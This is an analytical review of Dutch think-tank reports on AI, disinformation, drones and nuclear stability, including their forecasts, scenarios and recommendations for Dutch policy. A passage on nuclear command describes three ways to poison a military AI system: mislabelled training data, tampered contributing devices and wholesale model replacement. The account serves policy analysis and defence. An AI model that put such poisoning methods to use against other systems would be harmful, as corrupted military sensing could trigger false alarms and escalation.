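In the chapter on sovereignty, Bekkers and colleagues expect foreign interference in Western democracies to increase, mainly because great-power rivalry gives states more reason to interfere. AI and quantum technology would greatly increase their ability to do so, and states could also buy capabilities they lack from private companies. One example in the appendix is "Team Jorge", an Israeli group that used bots and disinformation and was reportedly involved in 33 presidential elections.

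In the appendix, Bekkers and colleagues write that AI would quickly make deepfakes more realistic and easy to produce with freely available tools. Fake accounts would become increasingly automated, so campaigns could respond quickly to the news. Practically every state would be able to run such campaigns, but a few, above all China and the United States, could also invest in advanced technology that others would not have. In this account, AI helps both small actors and great powers, which combines the concern about empowered outsiders in the 2017 edition with the interest in rivalry between states in the 2020 edition.

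The technical side of this forecast has held up well, as convincing fake video and audio are now cheap and easy to make. The forecast was not entirely original, because the appendix relies here on two studies from 2021. The edition does not explain how quantum technology would help anyone interfere in an election.

To illustrate the threat, Bekkers and colleagues wrote four scenarios. The first, *De meeste stemmen gelden* ("The most votes count"), is set in the run-up to the European elections of June 2024. Russia starts a disinformation offensive on X and TikTok, using thousands of fake accounts and deepfakes that ordinary citizens cannot tell from real images and sound. It then secretly manipulates an online voting guide so that it advises every user to vote for the most pro-European parties. The fake accounts spread the news, and the website has to go offline. Other voting guides also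 go offline as a precaution. Finally, Russia leaks emails from the EU's diplomatic mission in Washington in which officials write contemptuously about anti-EU parties. Turnout is historically low, and anti-European and right-wing populist parties win a disproportionately large victory.

The real election went differently. According to the European Parliament's official results, turnout was just under 51%, almost the same as in 2019 and well above the low of under 43% in 2014. Radical-right parties gained seats, but the pro-European groups in the centre kept their majority. Russia tried to interfere. In March 2024, for instance, the Czech government sanctioned the website Voice of Europe for being part of a Russian influence operation. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, monitored the campaign and found a steady flow of disinformation but no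 major incident that disrupted the vote.

This does not refute the edition, since a scenario illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast. Bekkers and colleagues do make a related forecast, writing that the uncertainty is less about whether such interference will take place than about its form and impact. Interference did take place, and 2024 is one case in which its impact was apparently limited. A deepfake could still have a larger impact in a closer election or with better timing.

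The scenario is also weaker evidence about AI than its deepfakes suggest. The two most damaging events, the manipulation of the voting guide and the leak of emails, are ordinary hacking that Russia could have done without AI. The deepfakes come early, and Bekkers and colleagues describe no separate effect from them. They also don't explain why a scandal over voting guides would keep people at home, when it might just as well anger them into voting.

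In another scenario, Curaçao installs Chinese surveillance cameras on a large scale after a wave of robberies in August 2026, and the Chinese consul offers to train the local police. The danger is dependence, which builds up slowly and mostly by legal means, so a government may find it harder to resist than a fake video.

Bekkers and colleagues wrote that Western countries' technology for countermeasures was also improving and that social media platforms had become better at tracing campaigns to those responsible. But they described the contest as unequal, because autocracies could take countermeasures without worrying much about people's rights.

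### Drones and armed conflict

Drones appear once in the main report, in a passage on terrorism and other violence by non-state groups. Bekkers and colleagues write that means of violence such as drones are becoming available to more people, which makes such groups more lethal. They forecast a higher risk because of this and because the groups increasingly operate across borders, can recruit in rich and poor countries alike, and are more willing to use large-scale violence. The forecast is a reasoned judgement, as they admit that they have neither systematic historical comparisons nor predictive models for this kind of conflict.

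Drones come up only here, which is odd because Russia and Ukraine were both using them in very large numbers by January 2024, and the same chapter recommends that Europe prepare for war on an industrial scale. In the appendix on armed conflict, Bekkers and colleagues argue that hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and missile defence are among the developments undermining strategic stability between the nuclear powers, but they do not discuss AI, drones or autonomous weapons.

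The appendix uses worldwide defence spending to measure military capability between states. This spending had risen by 19% in a decade to a record $2,240 billion. The appendix also reports that NATO countries' spending on equipment and related research grew from $122 billion in 2014 to $384.5 billion in 2023. These totals, like the 2020 edition's single indicator for research and procurement, can show that states are arming, but not that the kinds of weapons they have are changing.

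The review of international norms does not assess any norms for military AI. It covers five areas: the integrity of states, nuclear weapons, the laws of war, terrorism and organised crime, and cyberspace. In cyberspace, Bekkers and colleagues find that support for norms has grown over the past decade but compliance with the rules has not improved.

One idea in the main report could have led to a discussion of AI. In a list of ten lessons from past rivalries between great powers, Bekkers and colleagues note that uncertainty about an opponent rises in periods of rapid technological change, but they don't develop the point. If they are right, fast progress in AI would raise the risk of war even if nobody used AI as a weapon, because each side would know less about what the other could do.

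By comparison, geo-engineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, has its own entry in the climate chapter. Bekkers and colleagues report that researchers disagree about its effects, that states might one day use it as a weapon, and that there are no international guidelines for developing or using it. They also class China as an opposing actor on this subject. They could have given AI a similar entry under armed conflict, since the format let them examine a single technology's risks and rules together.

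### Technology in the 2025 edition

No chapter or section title in *Chaos, Orde en Machtspolitiek*, the 2025 edition, mentions AI or technology, and the summary does not mention AI, chips or drones. The summary does say that major technological challenges call for flexibility, which Bekkers and colleagues think democracies are better at than autocracies. A year earlier, they had stressed the advantage of autocracies in fighting interference. The emphasis has changed noticeably, but the two views are compatible, since a government that censors quickly may still be slow to adapt.

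Technology matters in this edition mainly as part of Europe's economic position. The chapter on economy and power has one section on economic parity between China and the United States and one on Europe's strategic autonomy. In the summary, Bekkers and colleagues recommend that the EU strengthen its competitiveness, for example by carrying out the proposals of Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. They describe Draghi's September 2024 report as a visionary roadmap with feasible recommendations that should make the EU competitive, innovative, autonomous and resilient. Success would depend on political will, coordination between member states and a shared vision.

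Draghi's first priority was to close the innovation gap with the United States and China, especially in advanced technologies, so this advice covers AI indirectly. But the endorsement is too general to help a Dutch minister decide whether to spend money on computing power, research or helping companies use AI. It is also rather optimistic to call the proposals feasible when they depend on a shared European vision.

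Bekkers and colleagues described the obstacles to autonomy more concretely. They expected Donald Trump, who was about to begin his second term, to make allies join American economic measures against China, willingly or not. This would worsen the EU's problems with innovation and reduce its freedom to act. If European leaders could not soften the policy, the EU would have to reconsider its relationship with the United States and take a more independent position towards China. It could do so only if Europe's NATO members no longer depended on the United States militarily.

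This argument connects technology policy to defence more closely than anything in the 2023 edition. A country that relies on American troops will find it hard to refuse an American request to stop selling chip machines to China, so Europe cannot gain technological autonomy through industrial policy alone. However, the summary makes the argument about economic policy in general and does not apply it to chips or AI.

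The scores for Russian hybrid conflict provide a partial check on the institutes' expectations from a year earlier. In the 2023 appendix, the institutes rated cyber capabilities, espionage and disinformation as rising and predicted that they would continue to rise. But in the 2025 edition, the score for non-physical activities was unchanged, and the increase was in physical attacks, most of which require no advanced technology.

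The comparison is not exact, because the earlier appendix covered all states and the later data cover Russia alone. Still, the emphasis on new technology in 2023 seems to have drawn attention away from cruder methods. Bekkers and colleagues' more general expectation in the main report was more accurate. They wrote that the Russian hybrid threat could well grow again if the war in Ukraine reached a stalemate, without tying this to any particular technology.

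Clingendael gave technology a larger role in its own Monitor for 2025–2030, treating emerging and disruptive technologies as catalysts that speed up or strengthen long-term trends. This may be partly because scenario writers have to decide what could push the world in one direction or another. HCSS started from the past ten years, and for most of that period AI barely appeared in the kind of data it used. Calling technology a catalyst is a weak claim, since better technology might speed up almost any trend, but it does require Clingendael to consider what AI might change in each one.

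## HCSS studies of military AI and autonomy for the Dutch government

HCSS has written far more about military AI in separate studies than in the Monitor. In 2017, the Ministry of Defence paid for a long study of AI through HCSS's War Studies Program. Around 2020, HCSS ran a project on robotic and autonomous systems for the Royal Netherlands Army, which included work on ethics and human control. Two later AI studies, on nuclear stability (2025) and defence planning (2026), belong to PROGRESS, the programme that also pays for the Monitor.

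### AI and the future of defence

De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, asked what AI would mean for small and medium-sized armed forces such as the Dutch. They defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and judged AI by how well it acts, whether or not it thinks like a person. This standard suits a defence ministry, which cares mostly about results, because a system that does nothing but react faster than any human can still give an army an edge.

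De Spiegeleire and colleagues distinguished three levels of AI. Narrow AI equals or beats people at specific tasks, such as chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence would match people at any task, and superintelligence would exceed them at any task. They said most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century and superintelligence fairly soon afterwards. They cited surveys that asked four groups of AI researchers about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance of such machines by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

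HCSS also cited a review of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts contradicted each other and did no better than laypeople. It used the dates anyway, because 2040 falls within the working life of ships and tanks that armed forces were then buying. This is reasonable, since planners can consider whether a purchase would still make sense if general AI arrived, even if they don't know when it will.

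When HCSS presented the study, it criticised most other studies for jumping quickly from AI to autonomous weapons and describing armed forces much like today's, doing much the same things with AI added. De Spiegeleire and colleagues thought AI might change what armed force consists of, and compared defence to firefighting. Cities in rich countries no longer burn down regularly, partly because of better firefighting equipment but more because of building codes and other prevention. De Spiegeleire's team argued that military planners think too much about beating the enemy's forces and too little about the security they are trying to achieve.

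They therefore set the levels of AI against four layers of defence, and suggested what a small or medium-sized country could do in each:

| Layer of defence | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Watch the leading countries and buy when an opportunity arises | Review whether the force structure is robust |
| Ministry of Defence | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
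| Government as a whole | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
| Wider network of partners in society | Explore new niches | Explore new niches |

Most research and spending went to narrow AI for the armed forces, but De Spiegeleire and colleagues advised small countries to focus on other uses. They expected competition between the United States and China, and possibly Russia, to make AI weapons powerful and very expensive. They argued that a country like the Netherlands would get better value by buying weapons its allies had developed. Outside the armed forces, it could adapt civilian technology, for instance to handle procurement or coordinate ministries.

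The twelve use cases in the study range from algorithmic targeting to analysing medical records and improving medical evacuation. One takes the idea that medical care should be predictive, preventive, personalised and participatory, and applies it to preventing conflict. De Spiegeleire and colleagues suggest that the sensors, data and algorithms people use for their health might be equally useful for security. They acknowledge that this would need public approval and privacy safeguards. HCSS nevertheless expected a debate on AI for prevention and resilience to be more fruitful than the one on "killer drones". That seems optimistic, because many people would find a government that uses health data to look for threats at least as alarming as an armed drone.

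De Spiegeleire and colleagues took superintelligence seriously as a possible existential threat. They recommended that defence organisations start thinking about it, and suggested that small and medium-sized powers could bring governments together to work out how to control it, which might even open new channels to China and Russia. Clingendael's AI scenarios of November 2025, by contrast, exclude artificial general intelligence. This keeps the scenarios closer to the decisions officials face now, but omits the development that would change those decisions most.

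#### What has been overtaken

The three levels no longer describe AI well. A single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, so it is hardly narrow, yet it does not match people at every task. The breakthrough came in natural language processing, which De Spiegeleire and colleagues had listed among the fields that might prove intractable. They also thought the boom might end in another "AI winter", a period of disappointment and funding cuts like those of the 1970s and late 1980s, but it has not. One of their wild cards was a "Sputnik moment", a vivid demonstration that sets off a race, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 arguably had that effect on companies.

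In 2017 most leading AI research was in NATO countries, which De Spiegeleire and colleagues saw as an advantage for Western defence. That advantage is smaller now that the best models anyone can download and run are Chinese.

### Nuclear deterrence and new technology

*Deterring or Spiralling* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) examines whether hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, space systems and AI make nuclear war more likely. Its discussion of hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks draws repeatedly on HCSS's *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (2022), one of the studies behind *Hanging Together*.

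Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a devastating attack. A state can protect this ability by building many weapons, hiding them, moving them, hardening their silos or loosening control over who may launch them. But leaders dislike being vulnerable, so they also try to limit the damage an enemy could do. They can plan to destroy its weapons before launch, shoot down its missiles or cut its leaders off from their forces.

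New technology can make such plans look more promising. In peacetime, a state that fears losing its ability to strike back may then build more weapons, and its rival may do the same. In a crisis, either side may use its weapons for fear of losing them. Ellison and colleagues stress that a state may feel threatened even if its rival does not intend to strike first.

Ellison and colleagues asked 25 security experts from several continents to score each technology's impact on stability from 1 to 5 for eight military tasks. The table shows how many experts gave a 4 or 5.

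| Task | AI | Highest-scoring technology |
|---|---|---|
| First strike against nuclear forces | 24% | Hypersonic missiles, 68% |
| Surprise attack without warning | 19% | Hypersonic missiles, 56% |
| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 66% | Space systems, 81% |
| Deception | 52% | AI and cyberweapons, 52% |
| Disrupting communications | 42% | Space systems, 85% |
| Delegating authority to launch | 42% | AI, 42% |
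| Concealing weapons | 28% | Space systems, 42% |
| Protecting weapons | 19% | Space systems, 47% |

These numbers are rough because one expert's answer can change a result by four or five percentage points. The percentages for hypersonic missiles fit 25 answers, but those for the other technologies fit 21, so a few experts apparently did not score everything. The experts scored the size of an effect but not its direction, so someone who gave AI a 5 for concealing weapons may have thought it would make deterrence safer.

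#### Finding the weapons

An attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power has to find nearly all its weapons first. AI could help by searching sensor data for mobile launchers and submarines, and by correcting a missile's course in flight. Ellison and colleagues write that such technology lets an adversary track nuclear submarines in real time. But they also describe submarines as so hard to target that they undermine the case for a disarming strike, and they give no example of AI finding one. The experts' low scores for AI fit this more cautious view. Ellison and colleagues explain the scores by saying that AI mainly improves existing functions, while an effective first strike still needs missiles.

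Fear of AI may do more harm than AI itself. Ellison and colleagues report that, in several discussions, senior American officials could not name a specific Chinese military AI programme behind their concerns about stability. The officials worked on defence and on export controls meant to limit China's military use of AI. The anecdote suggests that some of the worry in Washington rests on general expectations, though it proves little about China, since the officials may have known of secret programmes they could not mention. Ellison and colleagues also find it convincing that Silicon Valley companies hoping to sell AI to the Pentagon have helped to exaggerate the threat.

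#### Confusing the commanders

The experts gave AI much higher scores for disrupting command and control. Ellison and colleagues describe three ways to "poison" an AI system that, say, watches for mobile missiles:

- An enemy can slip false or mislabelled examples into the training data.
- It can tamper with the devices that contribute to a shared model.
- It can break in and replace the whole model with its own.

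Fake satellite images could make it look as if a launch is being prepared. An AI system could also raise a false alarm without any enemy interference, and analysts under pressure might believe it. Automated cyber defence software that hits back within milliseconds could damage an enemy's command system and look like the start of a nuclear attack.

The evidence here is mostly about ordinary military AI. NATO's science and technology organisation recorded cases in which image recognition mistook tanks for cars and missed tents, and in which simple camouflage fooled infrared sensors. These cases fall some way short of deceiving a nuclear early-warning system. Ellison and colleagues acknowledge that states keep sensitive nuclear systems off outside networks, and that infiltrating one can take an intelligence agency years. The analysis that reaches leaders from less protected systems is probably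 more vulnerable.

#### Delegating the decision

A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might let a machine retaliate for them. Ellison and colleagues consider such a "dead hand" by far the most destabilising use of AI in nuclear strategy. Their main example is the Soviet system Perimeter, as one of its designers described it in 2009. A high official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for nuclear explosions and tested its link to the General Staff. If it detected an attack and the link was down, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

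By this account, Perimeter needed no AI and left the last step to a person. Ellison and colleagues don't find that very reassuring. They compare it with Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that recommend bombing targets in Gaza, where officers reportedly did not have to check thoroughly why a target was recommended. If nuclear crews trained with a similar system, they might also get used to approving its recommendations. More generally, requiring a person to press the button achieves little if that person has no time to refuse and isn't used to doing so.

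American supporters of a dead hand argue that it would detect an attack faster and could carry out responses the president had chosen in advance. Ellison and colleagues reply that it would not clearly deter more than a declared policy of launching on warning. It would also take away the right of a president's legal successor to decide against retaliation and end the war. This objection is strong because it would hold even if the AI never made a mistake.

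Defences can also be destabilising, since a state that can stop most incoming missiles may be more willing to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defence. Ellison and colleagues use the treaty to show that rivals can slow an arms race, although the United States left it three decades later.

#### Is the alarm exaggerated?

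Ellison and colleagues call the debate on new technology and nuclear weapons "often both alarmist and unspecific", and complain about visions taken from the *Terminator* films. In the online summary, they go further and write that alarmist narratives often exaggerate the risks. The study partly supports this, mainly through its low scores for AI as a first-strike weapon. But they do not measure how large the risks are, and say that estimating them is difficult. Their warnings about false alarms and automated retaliation are also close to the stories they criticise. The study's main contribution is to separate the ways a technology could do harm, so that a government can worry about AI in command systems without assuming that AI can find every submarine.

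### Arms control with China

Ellison and colleagues want Europe to use shared fears about these technologies as a basis for talks with China. They recommend building on common concerns about space, being open about the purpose of hypersonic missiles, consulting more closely with France and Britain on nuclear matters, and keeping official and unofficial channels to Beijing open. They also suggest that Europe consider unilateral limits on using AI in military systems, especially in decisions about the use of force.

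There is some basis for an agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the United States and China pledged that AI would not replace human control over them. The United States, Britain and France had taken a similar position in 2022. But two months earlier, in September 2024, China had declined to sign a broader blueprint on military AI that over sixty countries supported. Ellison and colleagues explain that Beijing sees arms control in these fields as part of an American attempt to prevent China's military rise.

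In January 2025, two months before *Deterring or Spiralling*, HCSS published a study on keeping European AI innovations out of China's military. A government can negotiate with China while restricting exports to it, but the restrictions will do little to reduce Beijing's suspicion.

Promises about AI are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a government can change what its software does overnight. European states and Russia agreed to exchange military information under the Vienna Document, and Ellison and colleagues suggest extending the idea to research programmes. That would build some trust, but it would not show whether anyone had kept a promise about AI.

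The recommendation does not clearly separate nuclear command from conventional war. Unilateral restraint could put Europe at a great disadvantage in conventional war but would do it little harm in nuclear command, where hardly anyone wants to hand decisions to a machine.

### Drones in the 2026 study of defence planning

HCSS wrote *Defensieplanning* (Van der Meiden, 2026) while the Dutch government was preparing a new defence white paper. In it, Van der Meiden argues that planners should stop thinking mainly in terms of tanks, ships and aircraft, and instead ask whether the whole chain from sensor to decision to effect would still work after 30, 60 or 90 days of heavy fighting.

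In Ukraine, anything that moves near the front is quickly seen and attacked. Van der Meiden calls drones the new deciding factor in the zone behind the front, but only when combined with electronic warfare, defence against drones and deception. Both sides adapt their drones within weeks, sometimes days. The Dutch army is adding 1,000 to 1,200 positions for drone and counter-drone work, and Van der Meiden thinks a medium-sized country can gain mass faster this way than by adding heavy units.

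The navy is developing semi-autonomous ships that carry weapons in containers and sail with a crewed vessel. Van der Meiden warns that they cannot yet replace an escort ship, because the crewed vessel still has to provide command and control. In the air, he gives priority to surveillance and to combining data from many sensors, and would spend about €3 billion of an illustrative €6–7 billion package on this.

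Van der Meiden never mentions AI, although it would help with much of what he proposes, such as combining sensor data and selecting targets. When he recommends that units be able to operate "autonomously", he means soldiers and crews who have lost contact with headquarters. Yet the jamming he describes is also a major reason to give drones more autonomy, since a drone that can find its own target does not need a radio link. He does not discuss how much autonomy drones should have or who would remain responsible. A planner who followed his advice would want faster decisions and more unmanned systems, and would soon reach the limits that Ellison and colleagues proposed a year earlier.

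His advice also differs from that of 2017. De Spiegeleire and colleagues expected a small country to get poor value from developing AI for its armed forces, because they assumed that the important weapons would be expensive and American. They did not foresee how much cheap drones would matter. Their broader argument, that defence organisations should work closely with companies and researchers outside the usual arms industry, has held up better. The Ukrainian innovation units that Van der Meiden admires do roughly that, passing lessons from the front directly to workshops in the rear.

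### Use in Dutch policy

The Dutch government is not known to have attributed any decision on AI or defence to one of these studies. De Spiegeleire and colleagues were encouraged that the Ministry of Defence was already moving in the direction they favoured, and cited its research agenda for 2016–2020 and a conference it organised in 2017. But the agenda came before the study, so it shows at most that HCSS and the ministry had similar ideas.

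The clearest link to policy comes from a different project, an international commission on responsible military AI for which HCSS was the secretariat. Sweijs, HCSS's research director and a co-author of the 2017 and 2025 studies, reports that Prime Minister Schoof went to the United Nations to present the commission's findings.
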